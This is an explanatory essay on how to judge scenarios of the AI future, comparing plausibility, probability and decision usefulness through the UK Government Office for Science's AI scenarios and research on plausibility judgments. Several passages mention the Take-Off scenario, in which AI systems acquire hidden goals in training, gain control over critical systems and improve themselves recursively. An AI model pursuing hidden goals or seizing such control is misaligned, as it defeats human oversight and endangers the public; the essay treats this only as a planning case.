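# Plausible, probable or useful: how to judge scenarios of the AI future

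## Scenarios, forecasts and three ways of judging them

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners describe several ways the future could unfold, called scenarios, and check how a plan would fare in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a small set of contrasting, plausible futures. Firms and governments have applied the method to oil prices, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

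Anyone who writes a set of scenarios has to choose which futures to include, since there are far more than anyone could write up. Some people think a scenario should be plausible, others that it should be assigned a probability, and others that considering it should improve a decision somebody has to make. The choice between these tests makes a large difference for AI, because some of the futures that most worry specialists seem far-fetched to many other people.

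### Scenarios and forecasts

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios. In the mildest, Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, job losses stay within certain roles and sectors, and security measures contain most harms. In the most extreme, Take-Off, leading AI systems outperform human experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. They also have hidden goals, acquired by accident in training, and significant control over critical systems.

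A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. "Take-Off has a 5 per cent chance" and "AI will outperform experts by 2029" would both be forecasts. The Office makes neither claim. It describes the scenarios as tools, not predictions, and puts their likelihood outside the scope of the work. It also leaves out anything the UK government might do in response, so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and think through the result.

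We can score a forecast for 2030 when that year comes. The Office's scenarios are harder to score, because the Office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another. A set of scenarios is therefore not right or wrong in the way a forecast is, and it has to be judged on something other than accuracy.

### Kahn, Shell and the quarrel over probabilities

The practice began in military planning. According to strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the American research organisation RAND, started telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Chermack and colleagues date its wider use by RAND, the US military and the French government to the 1950s.

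The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought scenario planning into business in the 1970s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) records that Pierre Wack, one of the founders of scenario planning there, complained that forecasts tend to fail when a company needs them most, ahead of the large shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they do well until a large change comes and then fail all at once. Shell concluded that hiring better forecasters would not help.

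Shell's success is the original evidence for the method, but that evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The claim that scenarios prepared the company for the oil crises of the 1970s comes largely from two articles that Wack himself published in 1985. Peter Schwartz, also a former Shell employee, is the source of the claim that Shell reacted quickly to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a fall. Both accounts may well be right, but nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

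Shell refused to attach probabilities to its scenarios. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde) reports that this was because probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and Shell's planners did not believe that anyone could list what the distant future might hold. Former Shell employees went on to develop intuitive logics, a workshop method that builds a few contrasting stories from uncertain driving forces and requires that they be plausible. This method is now close to a standard. Other planners used methods that require probabilities, such as cross-impact analysis, in which analysts estimate how one event would change the chance of another. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the methods into three main schools, and Derbyshire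 and colleagues treat the dispute over probability as one of the field's important divisions.

Shell's objection applies to the Office's five worlds. They are not exhaustive, and the Office states that they are not mutually exclusive either. If 2030 could be part Slow Burn and part something else, five percentages that add up to 100 have no clear meaning. A forecaster could fix this by redefining the outcomes, for instance as "2030 resembles Slow Burn more than any of the other four", but that would be a different and much vaguer forecast.

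### Possible, plausible, probable, useful

A scenario is *possible* if neither logic nor our knowledge of nature rules it out. This is a very weak condition. Slow Burn and Take-Off both meet it, and so does a 2030 in which every large AI company closes in the same week for unrelated reasons.

*Plausible* is harder to define. Roughly, people call a scenario plausible when they judge it credible enough to take seriously, without putting a number on it, but they disagree about what earns that judgment. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call a scenario plausible if it is self-consistent, meaning that each event follows from the ones before it. Some of the people involved may think it exceedingly unlikely, as long as none of them can prove it impossible. That is little more than possibility plus a coherent plot. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories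 Through 2030* (2026) uses the word in a more demanding way. It concludes from current evidence that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate up to 2030, so here plausibility depends on what the evidence supports. With some ingenuity, a writer could give the week of company closures a coherent plot, but evidence for it would be harder to find. So when a critic calls Take-Off implausible, it helps to know whether they have found a contradiction in it or only see too little reason to expect it.

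*Probable* can mean that a scenario has been given a likelihood between 0 and 1 or, in everyday use, that its likelihood is high. Someone who wants probabilities on scenarios wants a number, and a low one such as 0.02 is acceptable. Hardly any detailed scenario is probable in the everyday sense. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written.

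Decision usefulness is how much considering a scenario improves a choice someone has to make. Unlike the other three properties, it depends on the choice as well as the scenario, so a scenario that helps with one choice may be useless for another.

Suppose a government department can afford only one of two programmes: retraining for displaced office workers, or a standing team with the legal powers and technical means to find a misbehaving AI system and shut it down. The benefits below are invented and use an arbitrary scale.

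| | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2 | 10 |
| Shutdown team | 2 | 50 |

Let the department consider only these two worlds and give Slow Burn 95 per cent and Take-Off 5 per cent. The expected benefit of retraining is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4, and that of the team is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.4. Slow Burn contributes 1.9 to both sums and drops out of the comparison. In general, the difference between two policies *a* and *b* is

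EV(*a*) − EV(*b*) = Σ p(*s*) × [u(*a*, *s*) − u(*b*, *s*)],

where the sum runs over the scenarios *s*, p is the probability of each and u is the benefit of a policy in it. A scenario in which the policies do equally well adds zero, however probable it is. Here Take-Off settles the whole choice, and it would still do so at 1 per cent.

That last result depends on the shutdown team having the same benefit as retraining if Slow Burn arrives. If the team's benefit there were 1 instead of 2, the team would be the better choice only when 40p exceeds 1 − p, where p is now the probability of Take-Off. This means p must be above 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent the department should still fund the team, and at 1 per cent it should fund retraining. An improbable scenario can therefore decide a choice, but whether it does may depend on how improbable it is.

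Defence planners have long found it useful to plan for events they think unlikely. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mostly drafted by language models and checked by its authors, gives the examples of a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Both call for full planning even if planners think them unlikely. The report also notes that a bare probability can be useless, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

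Beside possible, plausible and probable futures, the Office also lists *preferred* ones, which people want to bring about. Preference is a poor guide to which futures a plan must work in.

### Admission, selection, weighting

People who argue about the right test are often thinking of different stages of planning. A planner first decides whether to consider a scenario (admission), then picks a handful of the admitted scenarios (selection), and finally, when there is money to spend, decides how much each should count (weighting). The planner need not use the same test at every stage.

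The Office's original set of scenarios, created in 2023, shows how different tests can be used at different stages. The team took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which yields 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving thirteen. Experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The Office thus used plausibility to decide which combinations to keep and something close to usefulness to choose among them, but it never weighted the scenarios by probability. For the 2026 edition, it added Augmented Growth, a scenario with entirely new themes, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which is a reasonable aim but not one of the three tests.

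Probability can also determine which scenarios an assessment includes. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that assessors think less likely than once in 100,000 years. Somebody has to estimate a probability to apply even this low likelihood threshold. The two-year limit is stricter, since in 2026 it would exclude a Take-Off that starts in 2029, whatever its probability.

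Writers of AI scenarios mostly choose them for variety. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, "chosen not only for plausibility" but as diverse and thought-provoking starting points for policy. Mengesha and colleagues choose more systematically. They fix three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether a harm is intended, and collect a scenario for each of the eight combinations within each class of threat. When several candidates fit, they prefer the more severe.

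They then leave the scenarios unweighted, and say that anyone who trusts a prediction can add weights when the ratings are combined. But their main rankings depend on the share of scenarios in which a government capability would help, which gives every scenario equal weight. The choice of scenarios therefore determines how much each kind of future counts. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, and that the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too. Fixing the features in advance makes such a bias easier to see but does not remove it, and the authors concede that some bias may be unavoidable.

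### Deep uncertainty and transformative AI

The usual argument against assigning probabilities to AI scenarios is that AI is a case of deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that relates the main driving forces, the probabilities of the key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the same three parts. The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937, in a passage that Derbyshire and colleagues quote. He considered the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain because there is no scientific basis for calculating its probability, whereas the odds in roulette can be calculated.

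The department's calculation above followed what Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act, which means listing the outcomes, weighting them by likelihood and choosing the policy with the best average. It needed agreed probabilities, agreed benefits and a model of what each programme would achieve in each world. Deep uncertainty means that one or more of these is missing.

Sarma and colleagues use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky introduced that definition in 2016, and later writers often measure it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because AGI is defined by what systems can do and transformative AI by its effects,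 the two can arrive far apart. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The delay could be shorter for AI, since software spreads faster than wiring.

Transformative AI appears to meet every part of the definition. Researchers lack a shared model of how it would develop. They dispute whether larger versions of current systems will suffice, how quickly progress would feed on itself once AI does AI research, and how fast the economy would absorb the results. They also disagree about probabilities. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is real, since automating jobs takes deployment as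 well as capability, but the survey also found that the wording of such questions shifts the answers considerably. AGI is also a one-time event, so no forecaster has a track record in predicting it. Finally, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still have different values, and so weigh security against innovation differently.

Calling a question deeply uncertain proves less than it may seem to. Disagreement alone satisfies the definition, so almost any question could qualify if two parties refused to agree, and forecasters can disagree even when some of them are right. A deeply uncertain question can also be partly predictable. Sarma and colleagues hold that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value. But those trends leave open how capable the resulting systems will be and what societies will do with them, and Slow Burn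 and Take-Off differ on these points.

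## Plausibility in the standard scenario method

Planners who disagree about how likely Take-Off is can still build scenarios together using intuitive logics, because the method never requires them to assign probabilities. They do have to agree on which outcomes are plausible, and much of the content of the finished scenarios depends on that judgment.

### The eight stages

Published versions of intuitive logics range from five steps to fifteen or more, according to *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019). *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) gives a standard sequence of eight stages.

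First the group agrees on the issue, the procedure and the number of years to look ahead. Its members then write down driving forces, each working alone before they share them. In one example, the sticky notes include how far older people will take up social networking and how fast IT systems will go out of date. One note is numbered 124, so the list can get long. In the third stage the group sorts the forces into clusters and names them. For instance, the cluster "level of growth in inner city housing" includes interest rates, land zoning, the supply of cheap brownfield sites and confidence in the housing market.

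Plausibility comes in at the fourth stage, when the group defines two outcomes for every cluster that are "extreme, but yet highly plausible" within the chosen period. In the fifth stage, the group charts the clusters by their impact on the issue and their predictability, and picks the two that combine high impact with low predictability as factors A and B. In the sixth, it settles the two extreme outcomes of each factor (A1 and A2, B1 and B2), which combine into four scenarios. In the seventh, it lists the main features of each scenario. In the eighth, it splits into smaller groups that write the stories, setting out what happens, in what order and why.

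Suppose a city council is deciding what to do with its town centre. It takes housing growth as factor A and, as factor B, where office staff work. The example is invented, but the matrix would look like this:

| | Staff return to offices | Staff work from home |
|---|---|---|
| Building booms | Crowded centre, strained transport | Many residents, few commuters |
| Building stops | Many commuters, high rents | Emptying centre, closing shops |

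If nobody in the fourth stage had found a complete stop believable, the group might have chosen "building slows by a fifth" as the lower extreme. The bottom row would then contain two mild worlds, and the group would not reconsider a complete stop at any later stage. The word "extreme" is meant to make the group consider more radical outcomes and "highly plausible" to restrain it, but the instructions do not specify how far to go. In practice, the limit is probably set when somebody objects to an outcome and the others do not insist on it.

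The matrix also leaves out much that the group did find plausible. Ten clusters with two outcomes each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, of which the matrix distinguishes four. The other eight clusters can add detail to the stories, but the group never examines most of the ways they could combine.

Wright and colleagues expect the standard method to produce scenarios that are "plausible but not very surprising", because people who reason forward from the present rely on familiar causes and on whatever the media are discussing. One remedy they describe, the backwards logic method, starts from an organisation's objectives. The group imagines the most extreme success and failure that still seem plausible, then works back to what could cause each. For example, public alarm about the safety of a key product could cause a collapse in cash flow. The group then asks whether an even more extreme result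 could be plausible. If not, the members write down their reasons.

Backwards logic is still limited by plausibility, so it does not remove the problem. But the written reasons help, because someone else can check them later. If a group relies on its sense of what is plausible and records only the result, others cannot check its reasoning.

### Why planners prefer plausibility to probability

The two rival schools of scenario planning focus on finding the most probable scenarios, and leave much of the work to consultants who know the quantitative models. Users of intuitive logics instead work as a group to explore the limits of what is possible, "without regard to issues of probability" (Wright et al., 2019).

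One reason to test scenarios for plausibility rather than probability is that more of them pass. Suppose a group gives AI progress an 80 per cent chance of continuing at its present pace and a 20 per cent chance of slowing. It also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a few companies will keep control of the best systems, and a 20 per cent chance that access will become open. If the two factors are independent, the four combinations have probabilities of 64, 16, 16 and 4 per cent. Somebody who ranks them will start with the most probable and may never get to the least probable. If the group asks only whether each combination is plausible, it can consider all four. The 4 per cent scenario may deserve little weight in the final decision, but the group cannot know that until it has looked at what would happen in it.

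The same example shows how a ranking can narrow a group's attention. Once the members have agreed that one world has a 64 per cent chance, they treat it as the expected future and the others as deviations from it. They are then close to having a single forecast again, which scenario planning was supposed to replace.

Plausibility also makes conversation easier. People can discuss what an open-access world would be like without first defending a probability for it, and a manager can raise an unwelcome possibility without predicting it. Wright and colleagues similarly want a method for messy public problems to challenge people's assumptions in a non-threatening setting. Like Keynes, they also hold that a unique event may give analysts no basis for calculating a probability.

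These are good reasons to keep a group from discarding worlds too early, but they are arguments more than findings, and the same authors warn that anecdotes of success are poor evidence that a planning method works in general. A group also probably cannot leave likelihood out just by changing the word. "Highly plausible" sounds a lot like "fairly likely", and someone who privately gives a world a 4 per cent chance may call it implausible. Experimenters have begun to test whether people distinguish plausibility from likelihood.

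### What makes a scenario plausible

Definitions of plausibility differ mainly over whether it depends on evidence or on people. In 2013, Arnim Wiek and colleagues proposed that planners look for plausibility indications, which are evidence that something could occur, such as a similar event in the past or a present example elsewhere. In 2019, Sergio Urueña argued for a relational account, in which plausibility is a relation between a scenario and the people who judge it in a particular setting, rather than a property of the scenario alone.

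Wright and colleagues (2019) come close to Urueña's view. They treat plausibility as a shared sense of what is broadly reasonable that a group negotiates, rather than a limit that somebody imposes from their own beliefs. On their account, no single member can rule out a scenario merely because they find it incredible. A whole group can still share a blind spot, so facilitators of the more sophisticated exercises bring in outsiders with expert knowledge or unconventional but well-informed views, known in the field as "remarkable people".

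The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has asked whether a precedent makes a repetition plausible, which is a hard question for any definition of plausibility. For example, enthusiasm and funding for AI research have collapsed before, in the periods called AI winters. If precedent is enough, another collapse is plausible.

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the original set of scenarios from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), includes a small test of public opinion. A research company asked 32 members of the public to discuss the scenarios, including how plausible each one was. They disagreed about AI Disappoints, in which progress is slower than many expected and investors lose interest. Some thought it realistic because earlier waves of hype had not delivered. Others expected society's appetite for the next big thing to drive AI forward, which they could believe without denying the earlier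 disappointments.

A precedent proves that something was possible in the conditions of its time. To use it as evidence for a repetition, one has to argue that the conditions that mattered still hold, for instance that investors will again lose patience before the products make money. The case for a repetition depends mostly on this argument, which people can reasonably reject. So a precedent is an indication of plausibility, as Wiek and colleagues hold, but a weak one until someone explains what would cause the repetition.

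The reverse case is harder for an approach based on evidence. Take-Off as a whole has no precedent, because nobody has seen AI systems outperform experts at nearly everything. Its supporters can argue from parts of it that do have precedents, such as the software work that AI already does. But transformative AI is new almost by definition, and a planner who insisted on close precedents would reject Take-Off for that reason alone.

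Urueña's account easily explains the disagreement over AI Disappoints, because it allows that the scenario was plausible to some participants and not to others. But it offers no way to find out who was mistaken. If plausibility is a relation between a scenario and its judges, a planner can always get a different verdict by inviting different judges. The account is most useful as a reminder to ask "plausible to whom?" of every scenario set, but the grounds for those judgments still need to be examined separately.

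GO-Science calls its scenarios plausible in the sense that the experts it consulted generally felt they could happen. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, including senior people at Google DeepMind. In practice, this definition is relational because it depends on the judgement of a specified group, and a different group might have judged the scenarios differently.

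### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science worked quickly because it wanted the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Through research and workshops, the team identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It made each of the five an axis with two plausible but extreme ends, much as in stage four of intuitive logics. The standard method then picks two axes for a matrix, but GO-Science kept all five and screened the 32 combinations.

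The screening technique, morphological analysis, tests outcomes in pairs. Five axes with two outcomes each give 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes. Ruling out one pair removes the 2³ = 8 combinations that contain it, one for each way the other three axes can turn out.

A few judgments can therefore rule out most of the combinations. Suppose we put the five axes in a row, pick one outcome from each, and judge that the picked outcomes of neighbouring axes cannot occur together. These four judgments leave exactly 13 of the 32 combinations. GO-Science also ended up with 13, but it is unclear whether it got there this way, because its account of the method does not list the 19 combinations it removed or give a reason for removing any particular one. GO-Science says only that they were "particularly implausible or incoherent".

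Those two words describe different faults. Experts may later change their minds about what they find hard to believe, but no discovery will resolve a contradiction. A reader of the GO-Science report cannot tell whether each world was removed for being contradictory or for being hard to believe.

For each outcome, GO-Science's published material lists the other outcomes that experts considered most coherent with it. High capability, for example, goes with controlled access, less safety and low cooperation. The experts' reasons are mostly causal tendencies: big companies can afford the computing power, safety measures lag behind fast progress, and powerful systems may set off an arms race.

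The team cannot have used these pairings as strict rules, because no combination would have survived. The experts paired reduced safety with both low and high capability, which would have ruled out every safe world. The less safe worlds would have needed both open access and high capability, but the experts paired high capability with controlled access. The final five scenarios contain many exceptions to the pairings. The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a high access score means open access.

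| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | A pairing that goes against the experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | High capability, open access |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | High safety, low cooperation |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | None |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | High capability, high safety |
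| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Low capability, controlled access |

Unpredictable Advanced AI combines high capability with open access, which goes against the tendency, but its story makes the combination seem less odd. Several well-known developers leave the large companies because they worry about concentrated power. They join an open-source effort that links many narrow systems together and needs less computing power. The members of the public found this scenario largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting to happen.

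Of the 40 pairs, open access and low cooperation perhaps come closest to a real contradiction. GO-Science defined open access to include an unconstrained supply of chips, and low cooperation to include more disruption of supply chains. Taken literally, these can hardly both be true. Yet two of the final five scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI and the "Wild West", combine them. The first drops the unconstrained supply of chips from the definition of open access. Its chips are scarce, and the open-source developers manage with fewer.

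If that pair survived, probably few of the 19 were ruled out for outright contradiction, and most because experts found them hard to believe. This is only an inference, which GO-Science could confirm or refute by publishing the list.

Plausibility was not the only criterion, however. GO-Science left out any largely favourable scenario because it wanted worlds with problems for policymakers to solve, though it insisted that a more positive future was not implausible. The experts' final vote was not about plausibility either.

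All five scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI before 2030, an assumption GO-Science itself calls implausible. GO-Science gave up some plausibility so that officials could test their policies in each scenario.

### What the 2026 update changed

The Government Office for Science published new scenarios in June 2026. It added a sixth axis by separating job losses from the use of AI, since a technology can spread widely without replacing many workers. Six axes with two ends each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The Office says it used the same method as before, but it doesn't describe a new elimination or vote. It rewrote the stories using new evidence, workshops and peer review, and four of the five have a clear predecessor in the old set.

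This time the Office explained many of its changes. For example, it raised the score for use in AI Disrupts the Workforce, renamed Transformation Economy, from 3 to 5. This made the scenario more coherent, because jobs cannot disappear on a large scale unless a great many firms adopt AI.

The Office also changed AI Disappoints to Slow Burn, because it now thinks AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint. The bottom of the capability scale rose too. In 2023, the lower end meant systems that answered requests under human oversight and did little by themselves. In Slow Burn, which has the minimum capability score, AI writes nearly all code, and groups of AI agents plan, delegate and check each other's work.

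The old lower end had already become impossible by 2026, when the Office could cite leading models that complete software tasks of about 12 hours, without help, roughly half the time. Experts had accepted that lower end in 2023 as extreme but plausible for 2030. This is a single case, and the Office had chosen that end of the scale for being extreme. But it does test expert judgments of plausibility, and here the experts' range extended too far down.

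Alongside its scenarios, GO-Science's 2023 work listed "wildcards", radical outcomes that it considered possible but not likely by 2030. One was a system that keeps improving itself until it exceeds all humans at every task. Within three years, most of this wildcard had become a scenario called Take-Off, which does not go quite so far but has AI systems that automate AI research and improve recursively. If the team had screened out everything it thought unlikely and kept no list, officials who relied on the 2023 work would have had no warning of this possibility.

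The Office also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, because both dealt with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. But the two scenarios had different scores. Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability with open access and little use of AI. Take-Off, the only scenario in the new set with the highest capability, scores 2 for access and 4 for adoption. The new set therefore no longer has a scenario in which anybody can run the most powerful systems, or one in which such systems exist but few organisations use them.

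The Office acknowledges the second gap, listing among the scenarios' limitations that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold firms back. This combination was dropped because two stories were similar in a different respect, although it is neither contradictory nor far-fetched, given how slowly factories benefited from electricity.

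### Plausible, stretching and without likelihoods

The Office wants its scenarios to be plausible and coherent, and also "stretching", meaning they should push policymakers to question their assumptions. A scenario can meet these seemingly conflicting demands if different people judge it. For example, it can be plausible to AI experts and still stretch an official who expects business as usual. The more officials agree with the experts, the fewer scenarios can do both. The members of the public who discussed AI Disrupts the Workforce in 2023 already regarded it as inevitable, so it did not stretch them.

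The Government Office for Science also tells readers that getting value from scenarios requires some "suspending disbelief". This is sensible advice for a workshop, but it implies that a scenario can be worth using before its readers find it plausible. That makes it harder to justify removing a combination at the start just because experts disbelieved it.

Likelihood estimates are outside the scope of the update, but it still makes some judgments of likelihood. The change from AI Disappoints to Slow Burn was based on such a judgment. The Office also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated until 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier by then. Readers of both passages will conclude that the Office thinks Open Frontier is less likely than the alternatives, though it gives no figure and never directly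 compares their likelihood.

Users of the scenarios make such judgments too. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it assumed that highly capable AI will exist and focused on how the health system uses it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. The department says it chose the most relevant scenarios, but its choice rests on a belief about which futures will happen. In Slow Burn, one of the two it dropped, public opposition keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare.

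## Do plausibility judgments measure only familiarity?

When GO-Science's experts removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent, they may have found real faults in them, or the combinations may just have looked strange. Some critics of the standard method think that people call a scenario plausible when it resembles what they already know. Applied to AI, their argument runs as follows:

1. People judge how plausible a scenario is by how well it fits what they know.
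2. What they know comes from the past.
3. Transformative AI would break with the past.
4. So a plausibility test tends to exclude worlds with transformative AI, which are among the worlds that planners most need to consider.

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) argue for the first two steps. They conclude that planners who rely on plausibility will miss many kinds of extreme outcomes. Their cases are a pandemic and house prices rather than AI.

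The conclusion about AI also depends on the assumption that knowledge drawn from the past cannot make a break with the past seem credible. This is false in general, since people sometimes foresee unprecedented things. But good evidence supports the first premise, and even a mild tendency to reject the unfamiliar would matter among the people who choose the scenarios.

### Fit with what people know

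*A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) describes a plausible scenario as one that fits a person's prior knowledge. For example, most people have seen or heard of a balloon landing on a pin and bursting, so they accept that story easily. If the balloon melts instead, they have to suppose that the pin was extremely hot, and the story seems less plausible.

In this model, the fit depends on corroboration, complexity and conjecture. Corroboration, meaning separate pieces of knowledge that support the story, raises plausibility. A complex explanation lowers plausibility, though enough corroboration can make up for that. Conjecture, meaning anything hypothetical the reader has to add, such as the hot pin, makes even a simple, well-supported story less plausible.

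Take-Off probably does badly on all three. It requires conjecture, because its AI systems do not exist yet. The explanation is complex, because several steps must lead to the hidden goals and the control over critical systems. Most readers know little that would corroborate these steps. Connell and Keane built their model for pairs of short sentences, so it may not fit a whole scenario well. Still, it may help explain why an AI researcher and a transport official could disagree about Take-Off without either being careless. The researcher may know of experiments that support some of the steps.

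Something can also fit what people know without closely resembling what they have seen. Connell and Keane compare two imaginary winged creatures that cannot fly. One is small and nests in trees, and the other is large and nests on the ground. The first has more features of a typical bird, but the second may seem the more plausible bird, because we expect flightless birds to nest on the ground.

In an earlier study, Connell and Keane (2004) tested a cruder kind of familiarity by varying how often the words in a pair of sentences normally occur together. This had no reliable effect on how plausible people found the pair. The connection between the events mattered more, and people gave the highest ratings when one event seemed to cause the other.

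People can even supply the cause themselves. In *Making the Implausible Plausible*, Connell (2004) created odd stories by pairing unrelated events, such as a teacher misspelling a word and a vase smashing, and asked 36 students whether the stories were plausible. One group only judged the stories, and accepted 31 per cent of them. A second group first wrote down how long after the first event the second one happened, and accepted 42 per cent. A third group was given no new evidence but first wrote down why the second event happened, and accepted 65 per cent. For instance, the teacher might have stepped back to look at the word and bumped into the vase.

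An invented cause can make a strange story acceptable but not highly plausible. When another 36 students rated the same stories from 0 to 10, the average was 3.5 with no question beforehand and 5.2 after the question about causes. In previous research, ordinary stories of cause and effect had averaged 7.8.

These results are a problem for intuitive logics, because a group judges plausibility four stages before it writes the full stories. The clusters of driving forces already contain some causal links by then, but the group can still reject an outcome before anyone has seriously tried to explain how it might happen. A group might have rejected GO-Science's Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario this way if it had judged the outcome without the story.

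The same results make it less impressive when people judge a scenario plausible. If a minute of invention can double the share of odd stories that people accept, a skilled writer can probably persuade a sympathetic audience to accept almost any scenario.

Trust can also make an unfamiliar claim plausible. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) give the example of an astronomer who explains that a star explodes at the end of its life. A listener who has never seen a star explode may still find this plausible because the astronomer is trustworthy and explains it well. They add that students who critically evaluate explanations may change their initial judgments of plausibility.

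There is much less research on how people judge whole scenarios. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, drew hypotheses from psychology, philosophy, linguistics and narrative theory and tested them in an experiment on how users assess scenarios. She explains how their assessments vary with the method used to build the scenario, which suggests that form matters as well as content. *‘It’s All about What’s Possible’* (2025), based on six months of observing futures researchers in the German armed forces, reports that there is little empirical work on how people judge plausibility in practice. The first premise therefore rests mainly on research about short stories and simple explanations.

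### An experiment with three words

If people judge plausibility by the past, asking them for plausible outcomes should broaden their thinking only slightly more than asking for probable ones. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 264 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had a university degree or an equivalent qualification.

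After a short training in scenario planning, each participant studied diagrams of the driving forces behind two quantities, monthly deaths from COVID-19 in England and the median house price in the UK. They also saw the figures for August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths and £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months ahead and for prices a year ahead. About a third had to give "surprising" values, a third "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one quantity and a complex diagram, with more driving forces and links, for the other.

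The main measure was the range, which is the high value minus the low value. The average ranges were:

| Prompt word | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

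Averaged across the two kinds of diagram, the range for house prices was about £193,000 with "surprising", £91,000 with "plausible" and £76,000 with "probable". For deaths, the ranges were about 25,000, 7,400 and 5,100. The complexity of the diagram had no significant effect.

The next table shows how large and how certain these differences are. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The p value is the chance of getting a difference at least this big if the words had no effect.

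| Comparison of ranges | Deaths, *d* | Deaths, p (two-tailed) | House prices, *d* | House prices, p (two-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising wider than plausible | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.66 | below 0.001 |
| Surprising wider than probable | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.85 | below 0.001 |
| Plausible wider than probable | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The p values that Derbyshire and colleagues report are half as large as two-tailed tests would give, which is consistent with one-tailed tests. Those tests count only differences in the predicted direction, and they are defensible here because the researchers predicted the direction of all three differences. But two of the results they count as significant miss the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-tailed test: "surprising" gave wider ranges than "plausible" for deaths, and "plausible" gave wider ranges than "probable" for house prices.

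The evidence that the word "surprising" widens ranges is strong for house prices but much weaker for deaths. With the simple diagram, the surprising ranges for deaths had a standard deviation of 124,269, about three times their average, so a few very large guesses probably account for much of the difference from the plausible ranges. With the complex diagram, the surprising ranges were slightly narrower than the plausible ones.

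The paper also seems to mislabel its "absolute difference" columns, which should show differences from the August 2021 figure but appear to contain the participants' raw estimates. One entry for plausible house prices is £315,797. If this were a difference, the average high estimate would be about £580,000. If it is the estimate itself, subtracting the matching low figure of £215,673 gives the published range to within a pound. The ranges are unaffected, so they are the figures to quote.

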